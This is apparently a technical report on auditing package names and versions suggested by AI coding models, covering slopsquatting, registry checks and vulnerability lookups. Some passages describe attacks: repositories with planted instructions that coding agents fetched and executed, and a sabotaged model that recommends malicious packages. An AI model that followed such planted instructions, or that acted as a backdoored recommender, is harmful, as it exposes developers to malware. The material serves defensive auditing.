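| npm and yarn commands | Arguments of `npm install` and `yarn add` | Splitting `@types/node@20` at the first `@` | Blank names and impossible versions |
| uv and poetry commands | Arguments of `uv add`, `uv pip install` and `poetry add` | Having no rule for these tools | Sessions with imports but no installs |
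| requirements.txt | Each line's name, version and conditions | Discarding option lines such as `--extra-index-url` | No trace of a second registry |
| package.json | Every dependency group | Reading only `dependencies` | Missing test and build tools |
| Dockerfiles (recipes for containers) | The base image after `FROM` and the commands after `RUN` | Looking up operating-system packages on PyPI | Ordinary system libraries reported as hallucinations |
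| GitHub Actions workflow files | `uses:` lines and the commands after `run:` | Reading only one of the two | Missing actions or missing packages |

Standard-library modules need particular care, because Djire and colleagues showed that counting them as packages had inflated published hallucination rates. *The Range Shrinks* had no rules for extracting anything from requirements files or from uv, poetry or yarn commands, and acknowledges that its rates may be too low as a result. The same omission would distort an audit of agents more, because the agents that Sharma and colleagues tested mostly added Python packages with `uv add`.

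When a command such as `uv add` or `npm install` fills in the newest release, auditors should record that the version came from the tool. Otherwise they would credit the model with up-to-date knowledge it may not have.

Some manifests are programs that build the dependency list when they run, so no extractor can read the list reliably without running them. In one of Sharma and colleagues' runs, DeepSeek wrote a setup.py file that did this. The auditor should have a person read such files.

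A language model can extract names from loosely worded answers that parsers cannot handle. The extraction prompt in *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025) includes an instruction not to alter package names. This matters because a model might correct a misspelling that the audit is meant to find. The auditor can catch such changes by checking that each extracted name appears letter for letter in the answer.

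### One answer as a table of records

Suppose the prompt asks for a script that checks a list of websites, with instructions for installing it and running it on GitHub Actions. The model answers:

```
 1  Save this as check.py:
 2
 3  import json
 4  import requests as rq
 5  import yaml
 6
 7  with open("sites.yaml") as f:
 8      sites = yaml.safe_load(f)
 9  codes = {s: rq.get(s, timeout=10).status_code for s in sites}
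10  print(json.dumps(codes))
11
12  Install the libraries with:
13  pip install requests==2.31.0 pyyaml
14
15  Begin the workflow's steps with:
16  - uses: actions/checkout@v4
```

The extractor should produce five records:

| Name as written | Package | Version | Form | Line | Prompt and sample | Time (UTC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| requests | requests | none | import | 4 | 17, sample 2 | 1 Dec 2026, 10:14:07 |
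| yaml | PyYAML | none | import | 5 | 17, sample 2 | 1 Dec 2026, 10:14:07 |
| requests | requests | ==2.31.0 | pip command | 13 | 17, sample 2 | 1 Dec 2026, 10:14:07 |
| pyyaml | PyYAML | none | pip command | 13 | 17, sample 2 | 1 Dec 2026, 10:14:07 |
| actions/checkout | actions/checkout | v4 | workflow | 16 | 17, sample 2 | 1 Dec 2026, 10:14:07 |

The prompt and sample numbers link each row to the run record, which holds the model identifier and settings. `json` has no row because it comes with Python, and `rq` has none because it is only an alias. An extractor that kept only the first pip argument would have missed `pyyaml` on line 13.

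Line 5 imports `yaml`, but the package is called PyYAML. Wang and colleagues translated import names into package names with a public list from the pipreqs project, which covers 1,157 packages. The translation should apply only to imports. Names in install commands must stay as written in the record, because pip will fetch whatever package has that exact name.

Raj and Sahu translate an import name into a package name only when PyPI has no package under the import name. This stops an attacker's package called `cv2` from passing as opencv-python, which normally supplies the `cv2` import. But their detector also flagged `pil` as suspicious 36 times, although `PIL` is the correct import name for Pillow. The log fields they describe do not include whether a name came from an import, so the names alone cannot show how many of those 36 were correct imports.

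### Mentions, answers and distinct names

The example contains five mentions in one answer, and three distinct packages. Audits can count bad suggestions in any of these units, and the choice can change which model looks worse. Suppose two models each answer 100 prompts and mention 200 packages:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated mentions | 12 of 200 (6%) | 8 of 200 (4%) |
| Answers with at least one | 3 of 100 (3%) | 8 of 100 (8%) |
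| Distinct hallucinated names | 12 | 1 |

Model A looks worse by mentions and by distinct names, but a developer using Model B is more likely to receive a hallucinated package, because 8% of its answers contain one, compared with 3% of Model A's. Model B is also the better target for slopsquatting, because an attacker could reach all of its affected answers by registering one name. Reaching all of Model A's would take three registrations, one for each affected answer. The share of answers measures a user's exposure most directly, and the number of distinct names shows how many an attacker could try to register.

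Refusals affect each count differently. If Model B refused half the prompts and otherwise behaved the same, it would make 4 hallucinated mentions out of 100, so the share of mentions that are hallucinated would stay at 4%. The share of all prompts with a hallucination would fall from 8% to 4%. The number of distinct hallucinated names would stay at one here, but it usually falls when a model answers fewer prompts.

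In *The Range Shrinks*, GPT-5.4-mini had the highest hallucination rate of the five models by mentions, at 5.0%, and the lowest by prompts, at 2.2%, largely because it refused 31.5% of the prompts. Counting only the prompts it answered, its rate was about 3.1%, in the middle of the five. Even that figure may be too low if the model refused mostly the prompts that lead to hallucinations.

Averaging hallucination rates across prompts can understate the share of packages that are hallucinated. Djire and colleagues found that 63% of the Rust packages listed by one small Qwen model were hallucinations, but the average of the rates for each prompt was 40%. The average was lower because long lists contained a higher proportion of hallucinations, and a prompt that produced no packages counted as zero.

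An answer can lack a package without being a refusal, so the record should give the reason. Ong and Vikati could not identify a main tool in 357 of 2,430 answers, and in 57% of those the agent had asked a question or requested permission. In 34 of Sharma and colleagues' 180 unassisted Opus runs, the agent finished without declaring any dependency. Code that needs no package avoids the risk. An agent that asks a question has only postponed the choice, and the auditor can answer and let the session continue.

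## Checking that the suggested packages exist

Once the table of packages is complete, an auditor can look up each name in its registry. The auditor needs to know which names the model invented and whether the other names belong to packages that fit the code.

### How slopsquatting works

The attack takes five steps:

1. An attacker puts many ordinary programming questions to a model and collects the package names in its answers.
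2. The attacker looks for names that the model gives repeatedly and that nobody has registered.
3. The attacker uploads a malicious package under one of those names. Anyone with an email address can do this.
4. A developer later asks the same model, or a similar one, a related question and receives the same name.
5. The developer or an agent runs the install command. Before step 3 the command would have failed, but now it succeeds and brings in the attacker's code.

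Typosquatting, an older attack, relies on a developer mistyping a package name. In slopsquatting, the model gets the name wrong, so a developer who copies its command exactly still installs the attacker's package.

According to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026), Seth Larson, a developer-in-residence at the Python Software Foundation, coined the term "slopsquatting", and Andrew Nesbitt popularised it on the social network Mastodon. "Slop" is slang for careless AI output. The security company Socket used the term "slopsquatting" in an article of 8 April 2025.

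### The 2024 measurements

Spracklen and colleagues had described the attack the year before. They generated 576,000 code samples with 16 of the best models available in early 2024. To collect package names, they searched the answers for install commands, asked each model which packages its code needed, and asked which packages might help with the original question. Any name missing from the registry's full list counted as a hallucination.

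On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The models generated 205,474 different nonexistent names, and 81% of these names each appeared in only one model's output.

An attacker needs invented package names that models suggest repeatedly. Spracklen and colleagues took prompts that had produced an invented name and reran each one ten times. About 45% of the names reappeared every time, and about 60% reappeared at least once. Attackers can therefore repeat a prompt a few times to find names worth registering, and auditors can do the same to find the names to worry about.

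These figures describe models that few people still use, and measurement errors may have inflated the rates. For example, when Djire and colleagues tested eight small models, counting standard-library modules as packages raised the average Python hallucination rate from 24.7% to 32.3%. It is unclear whether the 2024 figures were inflated as much. A later replication used the 2024 extraction method and found no standard-library modules among its supposed hallucinations.

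### The 2026 replication

That replication is *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, by the independent researcher Aleksandr Churilov, who ran the 2024 prompts on five newer models in April 2026. The fourth version of the paper, from November 2026, covers 199,840 answers and replaces all the figures in the earlier versions.

| Model | Hallucinated share of package mentions | In Python | In JavaScript |
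|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% |

The best of these models did no better than the best model of 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, which had a rate of 3.59%. The large gap between commercial and open models has gone, at least for DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model in the group. The 2024 models invented more JavaScript packages than Python ones, while the newer models invent more Python ones. Churilov suggests that Python's inconsistent naming conventions make more wrong names plausible, but did not test this.

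The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the prompts have been public since January 2025 and the models may have trained on them. The models answered without tools, so an agent that searches the registry first could do better.

All five models invented the same 104 names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of models from four companies. Four of the npm names, such as `@ember/service`, are closed to attackers because only the Ember project can publish under their prefix. Socket judged the other 12 npm names registrable. PyPI's security team said that 41 names on an earlier, longer version of the list could be registered under its rules, but did not say which. An outside auditor often cannot tell whether a missing name is available without trying to register it, and so should treat it as available.

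### A procedure for checking names

Churilov's corrected method suits any audit that has kept the raw answers and their times:

1. Remove strings that cannot be missing packages. These include file paths, standard-library modules, names that the registry would reject, and import names that a known package supplies. If the model also told the user to install an import name, keep it.
2. Look up each remaining name in two ways. For PyPI, Churilov used the registry's JSON and Simple interfaces. For npm, he used the registry and deps.dev, a separate index of packages.
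3. Record a response of 200 as "exists" and 404 as "absent". Record anything else, such as a timeout or a server error, as "unknown".
4. Repeat both lookups at least 12 hours later, and call a name absent only if all four lookups agree.
5. If a package exists, compare the date of its first upload with the time of the model's answer.
6. Search OSV for records of malicious packages under the same name.

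| What the lookups show | What to record |
|---|---|
| No package in any of the four lookups | Hallucinated |
| A package that is older than the answer | Not hallucinated, but possibly the wrong package |
| A package that is newer than the answer | Hallucinated, and registered since |
| Results that disagree, or an error | Unknown |
| A notice that the registry removed malware, or a matching OSV record | Name with a malware history |

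The checks take little time. Churilov's two rounds took 14,821 requests, at no more than one per second to each service, and each round finished in under 90 minutes. The log should include the time and status of every response so that someone else can check the verdicts.

The date comparison can be wrong on PyPI, which shows only the earliest upload that still exists. If a maintainer has deleted the first files, the package looks newer than it is, and the audit may wrongly report a hallucination. Answers that a provider generates in batches cause a similar problem, because the auditor knows only when the batch started and finished. Churilov recorded a name as unknown if its package appeared during that window.

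### What mistakes cost

The checking method affects the number of hallucinations found. Earlier versions of the same study compared names with package lists from 2025 and treated import names as package names. They reported 1,394 hallucinated mentions for Claude Haiku 4.5, while the corrected count was 1,098.

| Reason for removing a mention | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Correct import of a real package that has a different name | 189 |
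| Package already existed when the model named it | 51 |
| Name that no registry would accept | 44 |
| Status unknown | 11 |
| Different spelling of an existing package | 1 |

The old method had overstated Haiku's hallucination rate by 27%. The corrected rate was 3.63%, down from 4.62%, and the other models' rates also fell by about a fifth. Of the 121 PyPI names that all five models had seemed to invent, 26 came only from correct import statements. Someone who blocked all 121 names would have blocked some harmless ones and learned little about the models.

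The study probably still counts some rare but correct imports as hallucinations, because the table that translates import names into package names covers only common ones.

A careless lookup can also make a model look better than it is. Without the date comparison, an auditor who checked the names in November would have accepted packages registered after April. When npm removes malware, it often leaves a placeholder package under the same name. A program that checks only whether the name exists will report the placeholder as valid.

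### How often someone registers an invented name

Churilov found that 25 of 2,282 invented names had been registered as packages within about six months. One had carried malware, which npm removed. Another was a placeholder whose publisher said it was reserving the name, and a third contained no code. Churilov did not inspect the other 22, so they could be attacks, precautions by researchers or unrelated projects with the same name by coincidence.

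An accidental release provided a test of whether publishing such names attracts attackers. The day after privately disclosing the list of shared names to PyPI and Socket, Churilov mistakenly put it in a public repository, where it stayed for six months. In that time, packages appeared under 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished names, or about 1% of each group. This is weak evidence that publication is safe, because the test was too small to detect a rise from 1% to anything below about 10.5%, and the public archive holding the list was downloaded only 20 times.

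At least 23 names that the models suggested had hosted malware. Thirteen were npm placeholders and ten were PyPI packages that no longer exist. The attackers may never have looked at a model's answers. Over half of the 104 shared names differ by a single character from a registered package, so ordinary typosquatters could easily have chosen some of the same names. Either way, a user who followed the suggestion while the malware was available could have installed it.

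### Why an existing package may be the wrong one

If an attacker has already registered a package name that a model invented, the name will pass an existence check. Spracklen and colleagues call this the illusion of verification. They add that attackers can write a convincing README, publish false documentation and set up a GitHub repository that resembles a legitimate project's. Even a developer who inspects the package may therefore be fooled.

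A package can be wrong without being malicious. A Python program that uses the package tabula-py to extract tables from PDF files loads it with `import tabula`. On PyPI, tabula is a different project. If a model suggests `pip install tabula`, the command succeeds, but the program probably fails.

Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, found a similar collision. The model MiniMax-M2.7 recommended `pip install pywfm` for reading files from an oscilloscope, an instrument that records electrical signals. PyPI has a package called pywfm, but it has been a wrapper for a machine-learning method since 2015. The suggestion would pass an existence check, but anyone who read the package's description would reject it.

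Raj and Sahu tried to catch such cases automatically. Their detector flagged 179 package mentions as hallucinations, but 90 of these were for packages that exist on PyPI. They describe the existing packages as squats or low-quality lookalikes, which is too strong for most of them. Of the 90 flags, 54 were for six names, including pil, tabula and faiss, that may have come from correct imports.

The number of maintainers a package had and whether its page linked to GitHub accounted for 82% of the detector's signal. A hand-written rule that used only these two facts did equally well. Both are quick to look up, but an attacker can add a GitHub link in a minute, and many legitimate packages have one maintainer. These facts help an auditor decide what to examine first, but they are not enough to determine whether a package is the right one.

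A better test compares the package with the code that uses it. The auditor can check whether the package supplies the module that the program imports, whether that module has the functions that the program calls, and whether the package's description matches the task. The auditor should be able to do this by reading the package's files, without running them.

If a model answers without tools and names a package that first appeared after the model's training data ended, the model most likely invented the name and someone registered it later. An auditor should send such packages straight to a malware inspection, along with any whose name has previously been linked to malware.

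### When the prompt supplies the invented name

Models are much worse at rejecting an invented name than these rates suggest. Dasu and colleagues gave 17 open-weight models impossible requests, some of which asked for a package that did not exist. In one, a user on a deadline wanted to load settings with an npm package that nobody had ever published, and 16 of the 17 models wrote code for it. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave an install command, configuration options and a security tip.

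The models treated the package as real in 94% of the requests for invented npm packages, 87% of those for Rust packages and 63% of those for Python packages. They did much better when the user misspelled the name of a real package, accepting the wrong name in only 14% of those requests. They seem to rarely question a plausible name that is spelled correctly. Phrasing also mattered. Across all the impossible requests, models gave unfounded answers 64% of the time when the user wanted an example for internal documentation and 43% when the user was learning the language.

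These percentages measure how often models accept invented packages named in the prompt, whereas Churilov's measure how often models invent packages themselves. DeepSeek V3.2 invented 4.8% of the packages it mentioned when the prompts let it choose which packages to use, but it accepted every invented npm and Rust package that Dasu and colleagues named. An audit should therefore record whether each package name appeared in the prompt, and report the names that did separately.

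False package names can reach a prompt without any attacker. In January 2026 Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security described react-codeshift, an npm package that a model had invented by blending the names of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. It appeared in Skills that people had copied into more than 200 repositories, where other models could take it as an instruction. Eriksen registered the name before an attacker could. Testing only what a model suggests from its own knowledge would miss such names, so the lookup should also cover every package name in the project's Skills, rule files and documentation.

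### Invented repositories and Skills

Agents fetch GitHub repositories as well as packages. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, studied what happens when a user asks an agent to clone a repository, which means copying it to the user's machine. GitHub identifies a repository by its owner and name together, but people usually remember only the name, so they type something like "clone librepods" and the agent has to supply the owner. The models the researchers tested got the owner wrong for 92% of recently popular repositories.

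An attacker can exploit this by registering the wrong owner name and creating a repository under it, which Spira and colleagues call adversarial HalluSquatting. The repository contains instructions for the agent to run a command, so the attack can succeed while the agent is still reading the project. Slopsquatting, by contrast, needs the victim to install or import a package.

The researchers tested complete attacks on working products. The coding assistant Windsurf fetched their repository in all 20 attempts and carried out the planted instruction in 13. Cursor, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, fetched it in 7 of 20 and carried out the instruction in 5 of those 7. When asked to install a Skill, the assistant OpenClaw, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, fetched the false Skill and ran the planted command in all ten attempts.

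The repositories were recent and had become popular quickly. This suits the attacker because many people ask for such projects, while the models' training data may contain little or nothing about them. Cloning an old, famous repository is probably safer.

None of this involves a package registry, so a tool that reads only manifests will miss it. The table of suggestions should also include rows for cloned repositories and Skills. For each of these, and for each GitHub Action, the auditor should compare the full name, including the owner, with the address on the project's official site. As with packages, checking that a repository exists is not enough, because an attacker may have already created one at the wrong address.

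### Rust, Go and small models

The procedure needs changes for other languages. Rust packages are called crates, and their registry is crates.io. Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, extracted 48,494 crate references from code by six models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus, and classed 22.23% of them as hallucinations. But nearly half of the hallucinations were modules that exist inside Rust's standard library or another crate, which the models had treated as separate crates. Leaving those out would lower the rate to about 12%.

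Even that may be too high. Five of the ten most common hallucinations are the names of ordinary Rust types with a stray "t" in front. It looks as if an extraction program misread tab characters, though Zheng and colleagues do not discuss this. An auditor who lists the most frequent "invented" names before calculating any rates will usually spot such an error.

Referring to a crate in Rust source code doesn't download it unless the project also lists the crate in its manifest, Cargo.toml, so an audit of installation risk should start with the manifest. Once a crate is listed there, it can run its own code while the project compiles. Invented crate names also tend to closely resemble real ones. Excluding the misplaced modules, about 86% were within five single-character changes of an existing crate's name, and many were only missing a hyphen.

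Go has no central list of names to check. A Go package's name is a web address, often of a GitHub repository, and the Go tools download the code from it, usually through a proxy. Haque and colleagues counted a package as hallucinated if its address did not respond. This test can reject a real package, because a private repository may not respond to an outsider, and it can accept an invented one, because a working web page may contain no Go package. To exploit an invented name, an attacker would have to control the GitHub account or web domain in the address.

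Small models invent far more package names than the leading ones. Djire and colleagues asked eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to list useful packages for Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust, and found overall rates of invented names from 16.1% to 47.9%. In each of the three families where they tested two sizes, the larger model's rate was about 20 percentage points lower. Zheng and colleagues found no such improvement in Rust code, where versions of Qwen2.5-Coder from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters all had rates of around 20%. The tasks may explain the difference, since a small model asked for a list can keep adding names until it invents some, while a short program needs only a few crates.

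Compressing a model usually makes it hallucinate packages more often. In Haque and colleagues' tests, 8-bit storage typically raised the hallucination rate by a few percentage points, while 4-bit storage often raised it much more. A company that runs a small or compressed model therefore can't rely on the rates published for leading models.

### Reducing invented names inside the model

The remedy with the best result limits what the model can write. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PackMonitor*, built software that watches for `pip install` in the model's output. A model writes one token at a time, choosing from a list of probabilities. Once the command appears, PackMonitor allows only tokens that could still lead to a registered name:

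```
allowed = { t : some registered name begins with (name so far + t) }
```

One method lets a model write only package names that appear on a list of 706,618 PyPI packages. While the model is writing a name, the method sets the probability of any token that wouldn't continue a listed name to zero, and it lets the model end the name only when the name is complete. On five models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, the hallucination rate fell to zero from between 3.25% and 8.39%. The models' scores on a standard coding test did not change, and the average answer took 0.06 to 0.58 seconds longer.

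The zero follows from PackMonitor's design and holds only where PackMonitor checks names, which in the tests was in `pip install` commands in chat answers, not in manifests, Dockerfiles or agent sessions. The zero also means only that each name was on the list. When PackMonitor blocks an invented name, the model has to continue with a registered one, which may be as unsuitable as pywfm was for the oscilloscope. The coding test would not reveal this, since PackMonitor does nothing outside install commands. PackMonitor will also allow a name that an attacker registered before someone downloaded the list.

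In *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried instead to change the model's knowledge. They found the parts of a model that most affect its preference for invented package names over real ones, then trained a small add-on to those parts, about 731 kilobytes. The training rewards valid names, penalises invented ones and discourages other changes in behaviour. When the edited models recommended packages, their hallucination rate fell by 79.9% on the prompts used for the editing and by 65.4% on new ones. The reduction was only 34.0% for install commands and 12.8% for whole programs. The method mostly improved package recommendations, but developers usually ask for code.

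Retraining the whole model can achieve more, but with much greater drawbacks. Spracklen and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Coder on answers without invented packages, which cut its rate of invented packages from 16.14% to 2.66%. But the share of coding problems it solved on the first attempt fell from 72.6% to 45.7%. Few developers would accept that drop when looking up a package takes almost no effort.

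Prompting is easier to set up but less reliable. In Djire and colleagues' tests, retrieving descriptions of relevant packages and adding them to the prompt cut the average rate from 29.7% to 18.1%. This helped a lot for Ruby and Rust but made seven of the eight models worse for JavaScript. Having the models revise their own lists lowered the average to 25.6%. Zheng and colleagues found that self-checking reduced invented Rust crates by only two or three percentage points, and that retrieval helped less.

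A second model can check the first model's suggestions, but the two should come from different families. Raj and Sahu gave a larger Llama model the prompts that a small Llama model had failed on, and the larger model also failed on about 84% of them.

### If the supplier is hostile

All these experiments used ordinary models whose errors were unintended. A supplier who had sabotaged a model would not need invented names, because the model could recommend a malicious package that already exists. We have to infer how well each remedy would work against such a model from how the remedy operates.

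| Remedy | What it depends on | Value against a hostile supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to check itself | The model's honesty | None, since it can approve its own bad suggestion |
| Adding package descriptions to the prompt | The model using them | Little, since it can ignore them |
| Editing or retraining the model | Examples of the bad behaviour | Doubtful, since the customer does not know the trigger or the package |
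| Limiting names during writing | Control of the software that runs the model | Some, with a list of approved packages |
| Checking names at installation | Control of the developer's machine or network | The most, with a list of approved packages |

Limiting names while the model writes requires access to its token probabilities. Customers who run an open-weight model have that access, but those who use the supplier's own service would have to trust the supplier to apply the limit. Checking against the full PyPI list stops only invented names, but PackMonitor can also use an organisation's own shorter list. A hostile model could then suggest only approved packages in its install commands. It could still write an unapproved name in a manifest or hide the install in a script, where PackMonitor does not limit names.

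The organisation can close those routes by checking packages at installation. It can send all installs through its own registry or proxy, which blocks any package not on an approved list, wherever the model suggested it. This protection depends on how well the organisation vets packages, and it slows developers down when they need a new one. A less strict rule would block packages less than a few weeks old. That would stop most packages newly registered under names that models invented, but an attacker could register a package and wait until it was old enough to pass.

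A name that fails the lookup can still become dangerous after the audit, because someone may register it. A sabotaged model could keep suggesting a package that does not exist, which would look like an ordinary hallucination, until an accomplice registered the name. Ordinary slopsquatting, where an attacker registers a name that a model has hallucinated, carries the same risk. The organisation should add every invented name from the audit to the proxy's block list and regularly repeat the registry lookups to see whether anyone has registered one.

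## Checking suggested versions for known vulnerabilities

If a package exists and suits the code, the auditor next compares each suggested version with public vulnerability records. This is mostly mechanical, but how the auditor handles duplicate records, dates and missing versions can change the result considerably.

### The lookup procedure

For each version in the table of suggestions, the auditor should:

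1. Ask the registry whether that exact release exists, and whether its maintainers have withdrawn it.
2. Collect the OSV records for the package and test whether the release falls within each affected range.
3. Merge the records that describe the same flaw.
4. Write down the flaw's severity and the date it became public.
5. Resolve the transitive dependencies to exact versions and look those up too.

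Wang and colleagues counted withdrawn releases, which PyPI calls "yanked", as nonexistent. An auditor should give them a separate label, because pip still installs a yanked release when a manifest pins that exact version.

An OSV range can end with either the first fixed release or the last affected one. As the documentation on Docs.rs explains, the affected range includes `introduced` and `last_affected` but not `fixed`:

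```
affected if  introduced ≤ version < fixed
        or   introduced ≤ version ≤ last_affected
```

The program has to compare versions as numbers, because alphabetical order puts 2.10 before 2.9. It should also skip any record with a date in the `withdrawn` field, which cvedb's *Open Source Vulnerability format* describes.

Duplicate advisories are common because many databases publish in the same format. OpenSSF's *OSV Schema* lists 18 sources, and two of them, GitHub and the PyPI Advisory Database, often publish separate advisories for the same Python flaw. The security company Corgea's page on the *cryptography* package has 42 advisories but only 24 different identifiers. Most duplicates include each other's identifiers in the `aliases` field, so a program can merge them.

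### Cryptography 41.0.3, record by record

The photograph script's manifest pinned `cryptography==41.0.3`. That release exists, and it was originally a security update. A merge request on a German research centre's server, HZDR's *[Security] Bump cryptography from 40.0.1 to 41.0.3*, gives its release date as 1 August 2023 and recommends upgrading to it, which was good advice at the time. Models have probably seen many such messages in their training data.

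Some of the package's records do not match this release. OSV's *GHSA-jm77-qphf-c4w8* (2023) covers versions only up to 41.0.2, and its *CVE-2026-69247* (2026) covers versions only from 44.0.0. At least nine others do match, including three about OpenSSL, an encryption library bundled in the cryptography wheels: OSV's *GHSA-v8gr-m533-ghj9* (2023), *GHSA-h4gh-qq45-vh27* (2024) and *GHSA-537c-gmf6-5ccf* (2026).

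| Record | Public since | Severity | What the program must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GHSA-v8gr-m533-ghj9 | 21 Sep 2023 | Low | Use the faulty part of the bundled OpenSSL |
| CVE-2023-49083 | 28 Nov 2023 | 5.9, medium | Load PKCS7 certificates |
| CVE-2024-0727 | 26 Jan 2024 | 5.5, medium | Open a malicious PKCS12 file |
| CVE-2023-50782 | 5 Feb 2024 | 7.5, high | Run a server that uses RSA key exchange |
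| CVE-2024-26130 | 21 Feb 2024 | 7.5, high | Save a PKCS12 file with a mismatched key |
| GHSA-h4gh-qq45-vh27 | 3 Sep 2024 | Moderate | Use the faulty part of the bundled OpenSSL |
| CVE-2026-26007 | 10 Feb 2026 | 8.2, high, or 6.5, medium | Accept public keys on certain elliptic curves |
| CVE-2026-34073 | 27 Mar 2026 | 5.3, medium, or low | Check certificates that have name restrictions |
| GHSA-537c-gmf6-5ccf | 15 Jun 2026 | 7.5, high | Use the faulty part of the bundled OpenSSL |

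OSV's *CVE-2023-49083* (2023) has two aliases, one from GitHub and one from the PyPI database, so its three identifiers share one row. The OpenSSL records have no CVE numbers of their own, so an auditor who counted only CVEs would miss them. Wang and colleagues counted seven CVEs for this release in February 2026. These probably correspond to the first seven rows, although two of those rows are not CVEs.

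Duplicate records can also have different severity scores. OSV's *GHSA-r6ph-v2qm-q3c2* (2026) scores CVE-2026-26007 at 8.2 on CVSS version 4, while OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2141* (2026) scores it at 6.5 on version 3. The merged row should keep both scores and the CVSS version of each.

If a model suggested 41.0.3 in April 2026, the June record did not exist yet and should not count against the model. The auditor should therefore look up each version as of the date of the answer to judge the model's choice, and again as of today to find what the developer needs to fix.

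Choosing a replacement version takes another lookup. Release 41.0.4 fixes only the vulnerability in the first row, and the last fix in the table arrived in 48.0.1. But CVE-2026-69247 affects releases from 44.0.0 until 50.0.0, so moving to 48.0.1 would introduce a flaw that 41.0.3 does not have.

The auditor should also record whether pip would install a wheel or build the package from source. The OpenSSL records apply only to wheels, because people who build from source supply their own copy of OpenSSL. Finally, the auditor should date the lockfile, because the version of cffi can change.

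### Ten models and a thousand tasks

Wang and colleagues ran this kind of lookup on the versions suggested by ten models and published the results in May 2026. Their benchmark, PinTrace, contains 1,000 Stack Overflow questions from 2020 to 2025 whose accepted answers use Python libraries. Each model answered every question twice, once with versions in comments beside the imports (inline) and once with a requirements.txt file. A task counted as exposed if at least one of its library versions had a known CVE.

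| Model | Versions given, inline | Tasks exposed, inline | Versions given, requirements.txt | Tasks exposed, requirements.txt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 46.2% | 6.5% | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.4% | 50.5% | 15.5% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.3% | 50.7% | 8.5% | 30.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.3% | 54.0% | 51.3% | 23.2% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 71.9% | 55.7% | 45.9% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 94.2% | 50.4% | 40.5% | 36.9% |
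| Qwen3-235B | 62.3% | 51.7% | 43.5% | 36.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 26.8% | 36.7% | 59.2% | 44.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91.2% | 52.1% | 19.3% | 30.6% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 57.9% | 51.7% | 7.7% | 21.8% |

The inline answers exposed between 36.70% and 55.70% of tasks. Qwen3-30B was the only model that gave versions more often in requirements.txt than inline.

The ten models also tended to choose the same releases. The web library `requests` has more than 50 releases, but 75% of the inline versions for it were 2.31.0. For the web framework Django, 43% were 4.2.0. The ten most common vulnerable choices made up 26% of all vulnerable choices. A flaw in one favoured release can therefore reach many unrelated projects. Suggesting `requests` 2.31.0 also does not distinguish a suspect model from its competitors.

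Depending on the model, 72% to 91% of the CVEs in the suggested versions were already public before the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends. The typical suggested version was 9 to 31 months older than the cutoff. Wang and colleagues suggest that models recommend older releases because more web pages and manifests mention them. Researchers have also had more time to find flaws in those releases.

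The cutoffs behind these figures are uncertain. Six of the ten came from asking the model, including those used for the 9-month and 31-month figures. Kimi-K2.5 gave its cutoff as April 2024, but 95 of the versions it suggested came out later. Wang and colleagues think models guessed these version numbers by continuing a pattern. But Kimi-K2.5 was released in January 2026, so a wrong cutoff seems at least as likely. A later cutoff would make its suggestions look even more outdated.

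The tendency to suggest old releases doesn't depend on the cutoffs, though. The median release date was July 2023 for Kimi, June 2023 for Qwen3.5-397B and May 2023 for Qwen3-30B. GPT-5.4, whose cutoff didn't come from the model itself, had a median lag of about 16 months.

Wang and colleagues also report that 63% to 75% of the vulnerable inline versions had a high or critical severity, compared with 29% of all PyPI vulnerability records. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because a version with several flaws seems to get the rating of its worst one. For example, cryptography 41.0.3 would count as high severity even though four of its first seven records are medium or low.

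### Versions that the models did not choose

The study's tasks include only libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability, so that every task could produce a result. The exposure rates would probably be lower in a random sample of Python tasks, which would include many libraries with no recorded vulnerabilities.

When a model gave no version for a library, the study also assigned the latest release. This is a reasonable guess at what pip would install, but it mixes the model's choices with the researchers' assumptions. For example, Wang and colleagues counted `django==6.0.1`, the most common vulnerable version, 400 times across all ten models. That version was released on 6 January 2026 (Django, 2026), but nine of the models had cutoffs in August 2025 or earlier, and the tenth, Qwen3.5-397B, had one in January 2026.

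Django 6.0.1 almost certainly came from Wang and colleagues' rule for missing versions. They counted GPT-5.4 among the models that chose it, yet they also found that GPT-5.4 never suggested a version released after its August 2025 cutoff.

The vulnerabilities in Django 6.0.1 also became public only on 3 February 2026, when Django published six CVEs and the fixed release, 6.0.2. Anyone who installed Django after that without specifying a version would have received the fix. The study apparently combined a list of releases from before that date with vulnerability records from after it. `flask==3.1.2`, another of the five most common vulnerable versions, may have been flagged for a similar reason.

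The effect on the inline results is limited. Each of the 400 cases can account for at most one exposed task among 10,000 answers, so removing them would lower the average exposure from 50% to no less than 46%. The rule could also have affected other libraries, but GPT-5.4 left out a version only about 115 times in its inline answers. Even if each omission had accounted for a separate exposed task, GPT-5.4's own choices would still have exposed 347 of the 1,000 tasks.

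The requirements.txt results are much weaker evidence about the models. GPT-5.4 gave versions for about 176 libraries in that format, but the study counted 427 vulnerable versions, so at least 251 of them were latest releases that the researchers filled in. An audit should report the versions the model chose separately from those the installer chose.

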